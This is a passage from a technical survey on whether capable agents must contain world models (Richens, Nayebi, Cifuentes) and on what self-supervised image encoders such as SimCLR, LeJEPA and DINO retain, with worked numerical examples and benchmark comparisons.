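- start with some other action b, then try the transition 25 times and reach s′ more than k times.

The agent may take as long as it likes to return to s between tries, so its best chance of success with either plan depends only on P(s′|s,a) and k. Its first action shows which plan it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of reaching s′ at most 6 times is 34%, and the chance of reaching it at most 7 times is 51%. An optimal agent therefore starts with b when k is 6 and with a when k is 7. The investigator can use this switch to estimate the probability as 7/25, or 0.28. By repeating this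 for every state, action and outcome, the investigator can recover the whole table from the policy alone.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate P̂ is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with 25 tries has depth 51, because each try takes two steps and the opening action adds one. At that depth, the error is at most 0.1 for P = 0.5 and δ = 0. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound at depth 501. For rare events, the bound is much looser relative to the probability. At depth 51 and P = 0.001 it is 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent may be unable to tell such an event from an impossible one.

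The proof requires competence only at the either-or goals. Each transition has about as many of these goals as there are tries. An agent that succeeds at them has, in principle, the information to plan for any other goal about the same states, including goals that nobody trained it on.

The result fails for goals that the agent must achieve in the next step. Two buttons might switch on a lamp 90% and 60% of the time, or 20% and 10% of the time. An agent that wants the lamp on presses the first button in both cases, so its choice shows only which probability is larger. Richens and colleagues prove that no single transition probability can be bounded from the agent's behaviour, even if the agent is optimal for every one-step goal. The same behaviour would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability could be anything.

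In their experiment, agents learned a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With queries of up to 50 tries, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked because their average performance was good.

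Longer queries hardly helped, and the error for the most experienced agents levelled off at 0.031. The agents' own estimates were probably off by about as much. Ten thousand random steps include about 100 tries of each action in each state, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The queries therefore seem to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their errors. All these agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model that designers built in, but not that an agent built without one develops one.

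### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Nobody can check an agent on every goal, and many practical agents choose some actions at random. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that *regret*, the share of attainable success the agent misses, is low on average over a given set of tests. Nayebi still recovers the transition probabilities approximately under this weaker assumption, but the guarantee covers their average error rather than the error in each probability.

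Nayebi's results also cover agents that see observations instead of the true state. The agent bets on whether a given outcome will follow a given series of actions, which is the kind of prediction that makes up a predictive state. Such a bet shows only whether the outcome's probability is above one half. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bets are always the same.

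To measure p, an investigator can let the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeat this for K evenly spaced odds. The average frequency with which the agent prefers the outcome is an estimate of p, and its mean squared error is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05 if the agent has no regret and at most 0.15 if its average regret is 1%. The lotteries serve the same purpose as the ticket prices in the rain example, and they work even for events one step ahead. One-step goals without lotteries reveal little because the agent only compares one unknown probability with another. Adding a lottery or twenty-five repeated tries gives it a reference for comparison.

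Nayebi also proves that low regret can require memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a later event has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way on the event, so on average it misses 44% of the attainable success. An agent with lower regret on such pairs must remember the difference.

But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction its goals never test. If every rain ticket costs 0.50, an agent loses nothing by forgetting whether the chance of rain was 0.6 or 0.9, but it then can't tell whether to buy the first ticket priced at 0.75. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and keep only the distinctions those tests require, they have the same memory states up to a change of labels. The similarities between separately trained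 networks might therefore reflect similar training goals as well as a common world.

Even an exact table of transition probabilities leaves out some facts about the environment. If two drugs each cure half of all patients, the table doesn't show whether they cure the same patients, but an agent doesn't need to know this to choose perfectly between the drugs. Richens and colleagues describe a similar difference between what an agent must know to handle new goals and what it must know to handle new environments. If one feature of the state affects another within a single time step, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one is the cause. It would need to know if someone changed the environment by interfering with one of them.

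*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) still requires competence at every goal, but extends the theorem to agents that randomise, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the two plans by tossing a coin every time, and nothing could be learned from its choices.

Cifuentes also found simpler queries, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures instead of counting successes. Suppose again that P is 0.3, and the agent can choose between one success and a run of m failures. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240, so an optimal agent prefers the failures when m is 3 and the success when m is 4. These two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. The method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n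 as the goal depth n grows, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

The extension to partial observation implies that an agent's near-optimal behaviour reveals how states are connected even if they all look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. It also has unlimited time, so after it chooses its opening action, wandering at random works as well as any plan. If the goals referred to observations instead, such an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if faster success counted for more.

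### Whether the agent stores the model or uses it

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy determines a world model, but they acknowledge that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could answer all their queries with a simple table that lists, for each transition, the value of k at which to change plans, and it could return to s by wandering at random. The table would still contain the transition probabilities, since each one is approximately k divided by the number of tries. But it would not contain a procedure for combining them into a route to a place that no query had mentioned.

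It is harder to argue that the agent lacks the information altogether. In these queries the agent chooses its opening action before any of the tries, so it cannot learn the probability by experiment, and the current state doesn't reveal it either. The rule that selects the action must therefore already contain the knowledge in some form. In the settings of Wentworth and Nayebi, the earlier data are gone by the time the agent acts, so its memory must hold anything it needs from them. But like the test for sufficiency, these arguments don't account for how hard it is to extract the information for any other use.

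Whether an agent has a model can also depend on who is describing it. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a good regulator as an agent that, from suitable starting conditions, keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states forever. The paper proves that an observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with what it senses. These beliefs depend on which good states and starting conditions the observer chooses, and they may be trivial. The fixed putter's only belief would be that the hole is somewhere on the green, and it would never change. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why many simple robots do their jobs with no apparent model.

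To find out whether an agent uses a model of its environment, researchers have to intervene inside the agent. They look for activity that seems to represent some feature of the environment, alter it, and check whether the agent acts as if the feature had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that a probe trained to find such activity may contain part of the model that the agent lacks. Querying the policy avoids that problem but can miss knowledge that the agent fails to act on because it plans badly.

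### Models that leave things out

An agent with fewer goals can make do with much less than the full table. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this idea a precise form, *value equivalence*. Many agents plan by giving each state a value v(s), the total reward they expect from that state onwards. To rate an action, they add the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state:

r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′),

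where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of value functions, if it always gives the same answer as the environment when a policy from the set chooses the actions and v is one of the functions.

A model that gives the right values for one goal can still be quite wrong about what will happen. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. A model in which the action always leads to a third state, worth 5, gives the right expected value. But if someone later asks the agent to reach B, the model predicts that the action will never get there, although it does half the time.

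Adding more value functions narrows the choice of models. In an environment with m states, the expected values of m − 1 suitably different functions are enough to determine all the transition probabilities for an action, because the probabilities must also add up to 1. For a large enough set of policies and functions, only an exact model is value equivalent.

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules, trains its model in a similar way. It turns an observation into a hidden vector and updates that vector for each move it simulates. The network is trained to predict scores, values and good moves, but not the next board or screen, so the model can omit scenery that doesn't affect the game. In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that this model could not reliably evaluate policies unlike those encountered in training, which limited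 how much the agent could gain from further planning.

A model can also leave out actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines an *affordance* as a combination of a situation and an action that will have its intended effect there. For example, a robot arm can pick up the red block if nothing is on top of it. A partial model predicts the results of only these combinations. By an argument like that of Richens and colleagues, an agent that does well at most tasks made up of such actions must have accurate information about their results, but it may know nothing about the results of other actions.

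Leaving out actions can make planning much faster. If 40 actions are possible at each step and only one five-action sequence solves a task, a random search takes 40⁵ attempts on average, or about 100 million. With five possible actions per step, it takes 3,125. But if the solution includes an action the model leaves out, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the excluded actions a small probability, which an adaptive rule adjusts. They prove that the search then takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as it would with the best fixed probability for each task, where L is the length of the sequence. For five steps, the factor is about 35.

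One test of the idea used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. With three blocks and a limit of four search runs, the full version, which considered every action, never found a solution. In the partial version, the language model also chose which actions to consider, and the search found a solution after 2.75 runs on average. The partial version made slightly more calls to the language model, 43 against 40, because choosing the actions also took calls. When a program supplied the correct affordances, 16 calls were enough. Over four repetitions with seven blocks, the partial version earned an average reward of 0.21, against −0.84 for the full version. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, wrong affordances alone made the search fail badly.

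### New rewards without new planning

An agent with a world model still has to plan after it learns its goal. *Successor features*, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, store the results of planning ahead of time. A designer chooses features φ₁, φ₂ and so on that describe each step, such as the number of parcels delivered and the energy used, and assumes that every future reward will be a weighted sum of them:

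r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … = w · φ.

For each policy it has learned, the agent stores ψ(s,a), the expected total of each feature, with later steps counting for less, if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. The value of that action under a new reward with feature weights w is w · ψ(s,a), which the agent can compute with one multiplication per feature and no further experience.

Suppose a delivery robot has learned a fast route that delivers 10 parcels for 8 units of energy, and a slow route that delivers 7 parcels for 3 units. If each parcel earns 1 euro and each unit of energy costs 0.50 euros, the fast route is worth 6 euros and the slow route 5.50. If the price of energy doubles, the fast route is worth 2 euros and the slow route 4, and the robot can change routes immediately. At each step, it takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. Barreto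 and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of the stored ones. It may still not be optimal, because the best route at the new prices may be one the robot never learned.

A reward for not waking the neighbours falls outside the query class unless noise is one of the features or a weighted sum of them. The stored totals also depend on the environment. If a bridge closes, the totals for every route across it become wrong. In a table of transition probabilities, only the entries for the bridge would need correcting.

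*Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, don't require a designer to choose the features. For any reward that depends on the state, the value of an action is

Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) r(s′),

where M(s,a,s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′, again with later visits counting for less. M depends on the policy, and nobody could store it for every policy in a large environment. Touati and Ollivier therefore train two networks, F and B, so that

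M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data, and z is a vector that identifies a policy, namely the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z. When a reward arrives, the agent calculates z as the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. Substituting the approximation into the formula for Q then gives

Q(s,a) ≈ F(s,a,z) · z.

The policy that z identifies therefore takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state. The policy would be optimal for any reward if the approximation were exact. In 2022 Touati, Jérémy Rapin and Ollivier reported that, with good exploration data, the method reached about 85% of the performance of agents trained separately for each reward.

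The approximation cannot be exact for every reward if z is short. A reward on 1,000 states is 1,000 numbers, so a vector z with 50 entries leaves at least 950 independent ways to change the reward without changing z. The agent behaves identically for all rewards that share the same z, even if the best actions for them differ. In practice, the method tends to lose fine detail in the reward.

Successor features and forward-backward representations also assume that the reward depends only on the current step. A reward for visiting A and then B violates this assumption unless the state records whether the agent has already visited A. The sequential goals of Richens and colleagues are therefore outside their query class, although an agent with a full table of transition probabilities could plan for these goals by tracking its own progress.

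## Training general-purpose representations without a named task

Successor features work only for rewards built from features that a designer listed in advance. Engineers who work with images usually want to avoid such a list. They train an encoder network to turn any image into a vector, so that someone with a new question and a few labelled examples can answer it by training a small predictor on the vectors. *Self-supervised learning* trains the encoder on unlabelled images without a named task, but the training procedure still determines what information the vectors retain.

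### Matching two views of one image

In *contrastive learning*, the engineer takes a batch of K images and makes two *views* of each by cropping, recolouring or blurring it at random. The encoder f turns every view into a vector. For a view x, the network then has to pick out the other view of the same image, x⁺, from K candidates x₁, …, x_K. It gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·f(xₖ)), and pays log loss:

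loss = −log [exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / Σₖ exp(f(x)·f(xₖ))].

Training adjusts the encoder to lower the average loss, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes the others apart. For a batch of size K, a network that guesses at random has an average loss of log₂ K bits, or 9 bits when K is 512. Aaron van den Oord and colleagues showed in 2018 that the information shared by the vectors of the two views, measured in bits, is at least log₂ K minus the average loss.

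In *joint-embedding predictive* training, the network predicts the vector of one view of an image from the vector of another view, without comparing different images. The loss is the squared distance between prediction and target. Because the target is a vector instead of pixels, the network can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But it can also make the loss zero by giving every image the same vector. To prevent this *collapse*, some methods compare the network's output with that of a slowly changing copy of itself. Another method, VICReg, penalises coordinates with too little variance and pairs of coordinates that are correlated.

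### What the views share

Call the two views X₁ and X₂, and let Z₁ be the vector of X₁. The encoder makes Z₁ from X₁ alone, so the chain rule gives

I(X₁;Z₁) = I(X₂;Z₁) + I(X₁;Z₁|X₂).

The term I(X₂;Z₁) is the information the vector contains about the other view, and I(X₁;Z₁|X₂) is the information it contains about its own view that is absent from the other. An encoder that increases the first term and reduces the second is an information bottleneck with X₂ as its relevance variable. The engineer therefore chooses a query by choosing the views. Two crops of a photograph share the kind of object and the lighting. Two video frames a second apart share whatever changes slowly. A video and its soundtrack may share enough to identify an object but, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun point out, not enough to track it.

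Guarantees for later tasks rest on the *multi-view assumption*, which Karthik Sridharan and Sham Kakade introduced in 2008. It requires that either view alone be almost enough to answer the later query W:

I(X₁;W|X₂) ≤ ε and I(X₂;W|X₁) ≤ ε.

The excess risk of the vector under log loss then has a simple limit:

I(X₁;W|Z₁) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Z₁) + I(X₁;W|X₂).

Any information about W that the vector has lost was either in both views, which means the encoder failed to keep shared information, or only in X₁. If W depends on X₁ only through X₂, the last term is zero and the limit is the same one that natural latents provide. The rate-invariance theorem covers a similar case, in which harmless changes never affect the answer.

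Suppose photographs show vans and saloons, half of each kind red and half blue, and X₂ is a copy of X₁ recoloured at random. If the task is to identify the type of car, the last term is zero, so an encoder that keeps all the information shared by X₁ and X₂ is adequate. The term is 1 bit if the task is to identify the colour, so the encoder can meet the guarantee and still lose the colour completely.

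The guarantee allows this loss but does not require it. An encoder that kept every pixel recoverable would also maximize the information shared between views, as Michael Tschannen and colleagues noted in 2019. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun explain that trained networks discard detail anyway because the information two vectors share is H(Z₁) − H(Z₁|Z₂), and an easy way to lower the second term is to make Z₁ vary only in ways that Z₂ can predict.

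Ting Chen and colleagues measured this information loss in 2020 with SimCLR, a contrastive method that places a small extra network, the *projector*, between the encoder and the training objective. They included random quarter-turns among the distortions, then trained predictors to tell which of the four rotations an image had undergone. The predictors were right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output, but only 25.6% of the time using the projector's output, barely better than guessing. Engineers normally discard the projector after training, which keeps some of the information that the objective would have removed. The encoder can still lose information. In 2021 Linus Ericsson and colleagues compared 13 self-supervised encoders with one trained on labels and found that the best self-supervised ones preserved colour less well.

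One remedy is to reward the encoder for keeping information about its whole input as well as what the views share. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun report that Wang and colleagues added such a reward to three training methods and improved classification, object detection and the tracing of outlines. But the reward applies equally to useful detail and noise, and pushes the encoder towards storing everything.

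### Easy features crowd out the rest

Encoders can also lose information that both views contain. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and ignore the objects. Adding random recolouring to random cropping raised SimCLR's accuracy on object categories from about 33% to about 56%. Recolouring removes colour from the information the crops share, which helps the network represent objects but makes its representations less useful for later questions about colour.

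In 2021 Ting Chen, Calvin Luo and Lala Li added a random tag to each image, giving both views of the image the same tag. A few bits of tag sharply reduced what the encoder learned about the picture. This may be because the tag alone can remove most of the training loss. In a batch of 512, a 9-bit tag narrows the candidates to about two on average, so a network that uses only the tag cuts its loss from 9 bits to less than 1 and has little left to gain from using the picture. In artificial images with handwritten digits of different sizes on one canvas, the large digit similarly reduced what the encoder learned about the smaller ones.

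Yonglong Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 with videos of a digit moving across a photographic background. When the views shared the digit, its position and the background, the encoder learned mainly the background. The limit above still holds in such cases, but I(X₁;X₂|Z₁), the shared information that the encoder failed to keep, is large.

### Learning from many labelled tasks

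An engineer with labels for many tasks can train one encoder on all of them and hope that it suits the next. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, which Nilesh Tripuraneni, Michael Jordan and Chi Jin published in 2020, gives a condition for this to work. There are t training tasks with n examples each, and a new task with m examples. One representation is good enough for all of them, and each task has its own small predictor. Up to constants and logarithms, the excess risk on the new task is at most

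(1/ν)·√((C_rep + t·C_pred)/(nt)) + √(C_pred/m),

where C_rep and C_pred measure how large the families of possible representations and predictors are. If C_pred is small, m can be small too, because the training tasks have already paid for the representation.

The number ν measures *task diversity*. For every candidate representation, the extra error on the worst possible new task must be at most 1/ν times the average extra error on the training tasks. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are independent features with variance 1, and each task is to predict a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ with a₁² + a₂² = 1. Omitting u₂ from the representation adds a₂² to a task's squared error. If a₂² averages 0.01 over the training tasks, the omission increases the average training error by only 0.01 but increases the error on a new task that depends on u₂ alone by 1, so ν is at most 0.01. Adding more training tasks with the same average a₂²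 would not raise this limit.

Wentworth's repaired good regulator theorem similarly requires the games to be varied enough to separate any two posteriors. In both cases, the variety of tasks or games matters more than their number. The transfer theorem also assumes that the new task needs nothing beyond the shared representation, so a task that depends on a third feature is outside its query class.

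### The best shape for an unknown task

Even if two encoders keep the same information, one may arrange it so that later learning is easier. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that the best arrangement for an unknown task is an *isotropic Gaussian*, a bell-shaped cloud of vectors with the same variance in every direction.

Part of the argument concerns linear probes, predictors that give each feature a weight and add up the results. If the features are uncorrelated with variances v₁, v₂, …, the total uncertainty of the fitted weights is proportional to

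1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …

For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. With two features, variances of 1 and 1 give 2 units, while 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5.

Plain least squares predicts equally well from either cloud. The weight of the weak feature is ten times as uncertain, but it multiplies a feature with a tenth of the variance. The cloud's shape matters when an analyst penalises large weights, as is usual when labels are scarce. A penalty of 0.1 per squared weight shrinks the contribution of a feature with variance v to v/(v + 0.1) of its correct size. The last two rows of the table give the resulting squared error when the task is to predict one of the features, rescaled to variance 1.

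| | Variances 1 and 1 | Variances 1.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the weight on feature 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Uncertainty of the weight on feature 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Total uncertainty | 2 | 10.5 |
| Error if the task uses only feature 1 | 0.008 | 0.0025 |
| Error if the task uses only feature 2 | 0.008 | 0.25 |

Equal variances are the safe choice when nothing is known about the task, but the cloud with unequal variances works better when the task is known to use only feature 1.

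The other part of the argument concerns nearest-neighbour predictors, which average the labels of all training examples within a small distance of the new one. More of these neighbours lie on the side where the cloud is denser, so the average leans towards that side. Balestriero and LeCun suppose that the answer is equally likely to change in any direction. The part of the squared bias that depends on the cloud's shape is then proportional to

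J(p) = E|∇ log p(z)|²,

where p is the density of the vectors. J(p) is at least 1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …, with equality only for a Gaussian. The figures of 2 and 10.5 therefore return, this time as a measure of error in the predictions themselves. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) describes the result as *minimax*, meaning that no other distribution has a lower worst-case risk. The nearest-neighbour proof is weaker than that, because it averages over tasks that favour no direction.

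The views still determine what information the vectors contain, while the theorem is about how easily a simple predictor can use it. The two clouds in the table hold the same information because rescaling turns one into the other, so I(X;W|Z) is the same for both. An encoder could even produce a perfect isotropic Gaussian that described only the colours of an image.

### LeJEPA's objective and results

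LeJEPA makes two large crops and six small ones from each image and minimises

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg.

The prediction loss is the average squared distance between the vector of each view and the mean vector of the large crops. SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation, measures how far a batch of vectors is from an isotropic Gaussian. It picks random directions and projects the N vectors onto each, which gives a list of numbers z₁, …, z_N per direction. It then compares each list with a standard normal distribution:

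T = N ∫ |(1/N) Σⱼ exp(itzⱼ) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt,

where i is the imaginary unit and w(t) gives less weight to large t. The sum is the list's characteristic function, which identifies a distribution uniquely, and exp(−t²/2) is the one that belongs to the standard normal. By a version of the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections onto every direction are standard normal, the whole cloud is an isotropic Gaussian. A collapsed encoder fails the comparison in every direction, so LeJEPA needs no slowly changing copy of the network. The cost grows only in proportion to the batch size and the length of the vectors.

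On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a linear classifier on LeJEPA's frozen features reached 79% accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun also trained about 50 network designs on a ten-category subset, and all scored between 91.5% and 95%. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with later accuracy, so an engineer can compare encoders without labels.

The transfer results are more mixed. Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA, an earlier joint-embedding method. With all labels available, their 304-million-parameter network averaged 79.5% over eight other datasets, against 78.5% for I-JEPA and 80.7% for an improved I-JEPA. The improved I-JEPA also led at every smaller number of labels. LeJEPA did better on textures and flowers and worse on pets and CIFAR's small photographs, but it used half as many parameters and a third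 as many passes through the data.

### The dispute over isotropy

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, first checked whether LeJEPA's vectors have the intended shape. They measured the effective number of dimensions,

(v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …),

which is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, but only 1.1 for 1.9 and 0.1. An encoder with 64-dimensional vectors had an effective dimension of 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200.

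SIGReg does not prevent vectors from occupying only some of the available dimensions, because it cannot detect this in batches of ordinary size. Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 vectors to 48 of the 64 dimensions and adjusted the vectors to lower SIGReg. Every batch passed the test as isotropic. This confinement makes the variance differ across directions by about 0.10, while the variance measured in a sample of 256 from a true Gaussian varies by about 0.09 by chance. A larger batch makes the confinement easier to detect, but testing more directions does not.

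They also argue that the two halves of LeJEPA's objective conflict. The vectors for different views of an ambiguous image, such as a partly hidden animal, tend to point in different directions, and the network can reduce the prediction loss by shortening them. But in an isotropic Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction. Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths, on directions and on dependence between the two. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.0%. Dropping the penalty on dependence raised it to 81.0%, and PolarReg, a refined version without that penalty, reached 82.4%.

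These results support less than the paper's title suggests. If PolarReg's targets for lengths and directions are met, every variance is within 2/√d of 1, where d is the number of dimensions. In the 64-dimensional test, an early version of PolarReg had an effective dimension of 49 to 53, higher than LeJEPA's. The better encoder thus had more nearly equal variances, but it gave up the independence of length and direction. Also, the penalties apply to the projector's output while the classifiers use the encoder's output, so the comparison tests training recipes more than it tests Balestriero and LeCun's theorem.

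PolarReg's vector lengths are useful because it gives shorter vectors to images unlike those in its training set. A randomly chosen retina scan has a shorter vector than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph 95% of the time. For a slightly blurred photograph or one with half the contrast, the figure is 50%, no better than chance. The training views included random blurring and contrast changes, so the encoder had probably learned to ignore both.

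Das and Chaudhari object more broadly that equal variances are best only in the worst case, and natural tasks have structure. They cite *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024), which split images and sound spectrograms into components ordered by how much they vary. The components that vary most were the best predictors for tasks such as recognising objects and estimating depth, which favours uneven variances. But the components that vary least also predicted remarkably well. An encoder could therefore discard much of an image and still score well on the usual tests, so high scores do not show that it has kept the information needed to answer an unusual query.

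If something is known about the tasks, the best shape changes. Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *MM-LeJEPA*, write LeJEPA's argument in a form that allows for this. Let wₖ be the average squared rate at which the answers change along feature k. For a Gaussian cloud with uncorrelated features, the quantity to minimise is

w₁/v₁ + w₂/v₂ + …,

and with a fixed total variance, the best vₖ is proportional to √wₖ. If w₁ is 9 and w₂ is 1, the best variances for a total of 2 are 1.5 and 0.5, which give 8. Equal variances give 10, and 1.9 and 0.1 give 14.7. Even when feature 1 matters much more, the very uneven cloud is a bad bet unless feature 2 hardly matters at all.

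Bai and colleagues apply this to video with sound. Both the picture and the bark can identify a dog, but only the picture shows the colour of its collar. Tasks that use shared content change along matching audio and video features together. If the correlation between these changes is 0.8, the best cloud has a correlation of 0.5 between matching audio and video features, and its bias term is a fifth lower than that of an isotropic cloud. The true figure is unknown before training, so Bai and colleagues treat the correlation as a setting to tune. The resulting encoder was competitive with other published audio-visual methods.

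*Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (Jenkinson Alvarez, 2026) proves that no fixed shape is safe against every kind of structure. In d dimensions, any shape chosen in advance can have a worst-case variance up to d times that of the best shape for the actual tasks. This is the variance of the quantity being predicted, not the prediction error. The result therefore favors giving less variance to features that tasks may weight heavily, whereas Bai and colleagues recommend giving them more. The theorem shows that the best shape depends on the tasks, but it doesn't establish which encoder will predict best.

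The same paper proposes an encoder, HamJEPA, that does not aim for isotropy and predicts one view from another with equations from mechanics. It beat SIGReg by 9.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 with a linear probe. The gain remained in versions without the defining properties of those equations, so its source is unclear.

### Labels, captions and views

Training on labels produces a representation with a narrower purpose. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho showed that when training continues long enough, a classifier's last layer gives nearly the same vector to all images with the same label, so differences within a category, such as a dog's pose, nearly disappear from that layer. This fits Ericsson and colleagues' finding that the best self-supervised encoders beat the label-trained one on most of 40 later tasks, though no single method was best overall.

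Captions contain more information than labels but still leave a lot out. In a 2025 report, Oriane Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3, which Meta trained on images alone, with Google's SigLIP 2, which was trained on images and their captions. A linear classifier on ImageNet got about 88% with DINOv3 and 89% with SigLIP 2. When a linear probe was used to mark the outlines of objects in a scene, DINOv3 scored about 56 out of 100 and SigLIP 2 about 43. Dubois and colleagues had warned that summaries that keep only what a caption would mention have this weakness.

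Encoders trained without labels or captions also differ with their training signal. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen features from encoders trained on ImageNet photographs. Das and Chaudhari take these figures from the developers of VISReg, a variant of LeJEPA.

| Encoder | What it learns to do | ImageNet | Car models | Galaxy types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | Match a teacher network on crops and hidden patches | 79.8% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
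| I-JEPA | Predict the vectors of hidden regions | 79.3% | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| DINO | Match a teacher network on crops | 78.2% | 73.9% | 72.8% |
| VISReg | Match crops, with a test on the vectors' shape | 77.0% | 66.2% | 76.3% |
| MoCo v3 | Pick out the matching view | 76.7% | 67.5% | 73.1% |
| MAE | Reconstruct hidden pixels | 75.1% | 61.5% | 72.0% |

An encoder's rank on familiar queries is a poor guide to its rank on others. The two best encoders on ImageNet have the lowest scores on galaxies. Most of the differences on galaxies are small enough to be chance, but the five-point gap between VISReg and I-JEPA is not. I-JEPA also trails DINO by almost 15 points on car models, although it scores slightly higher on ImageNet and has a much larger network.

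### Generic or specialised training data

Galaxies look little like the photographs in ImageNet, so an encoder trained on galaxies might do better than one trained on ImageNet. In Das and Chaudhari's tables, small networks trained from scratch on about 16,000 unlabelled galaxy images reached 80.5% with SIGReg and 82.1% with PolarReg, compared with 71% to 76% for encoders trained on ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favours the specialised encoders, because their figures are the best test scores reached during training. The training method also matters, since DINO reached 73.5% when trained on galaxies, hardly more than its 72.8% when trained on ImageNet.

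Balestriero and LeCun likewise report that LeJEPA trained on images of 11,000 galaxies outperformed DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from far larger collections of natural images. The lead was small in one test with a single labelled example per class, where LeJEPA's best result was 31.1% and DINOv3's was 30.2%. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) also argues for specialised training for factory inspection, where materials and X-ray equipment produce images that are rare on the web.

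Specialised training can stop helping when conditions change. Das and Chaudhari trained one encoder on colour images and another on depth images, both recorded by day in simulated scenes, then added classifiers to identify the scene. At night, the colour version's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 30.3%. The depth version's fell only from 79.3% to 71.6%, because its sensor does not depend on light.

Results for microscope images of cells differed from those for galaxies. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) compared four ways of preparing the network DINOCell to outline individual cells. Adapting DINOv2's generic weights to unlabelled microscope images raised the score by 29.5% over a network with no such preparation. Training on microscope images alone raised it by 6.8%, and lowered it by 4.7% on one of three unfamiliar datasets. For networks that started from DINOv2,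 the adaptation step made much less difference than the generic weights.

In the cell experiment, unlike the galaxy one, the researchers fine-tuned DINOCell on labelled cells. Because this training used the original images, the network could learn to extract details relevant to the task that were missing from the generic encoder's output. A classifier trained on frozen features has access only to the vectors. The same limit applies to someone who archives vectors and deletes the images, who should therefore expect results on unanticipated queries to be closer to those for the frozen encoders.

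## Testing world models on variables they were not trained to predict

When a classifier on frozen vectors fails, the vectors may lack the information, or the classifier may be too simple to extract it. World models raise a further possibility: the information may be present and easy to extract, but the model may ignore it when someone gives it a new task. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) separates three claims about a representation Z and a variable W:

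- Z encodes W if the mutual information I(Z;W) is above zero;
- W is decodable from Z if a predictor of a specified kind can read it out with a small enough error;
- the system uses W if changing W changes the system's output.

The paper proves that encoding does not imply decodability, and that decodability does not imply use.

### Usable information

The condition for an adequate summary, I(X;W|Z) = 0, assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They fix a set V of predictors that the user can actually run, and write H_V(W|Z) for the lowest average log loss that any of them achieves from Z. The *usable information* is

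I_V(Z→W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W|Z),

where H_V(W) is the lowest loss without Z. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For linear predictors with errors of a fixed Gaussian shape, it is proportional to R², the share of W's variance that they explain.

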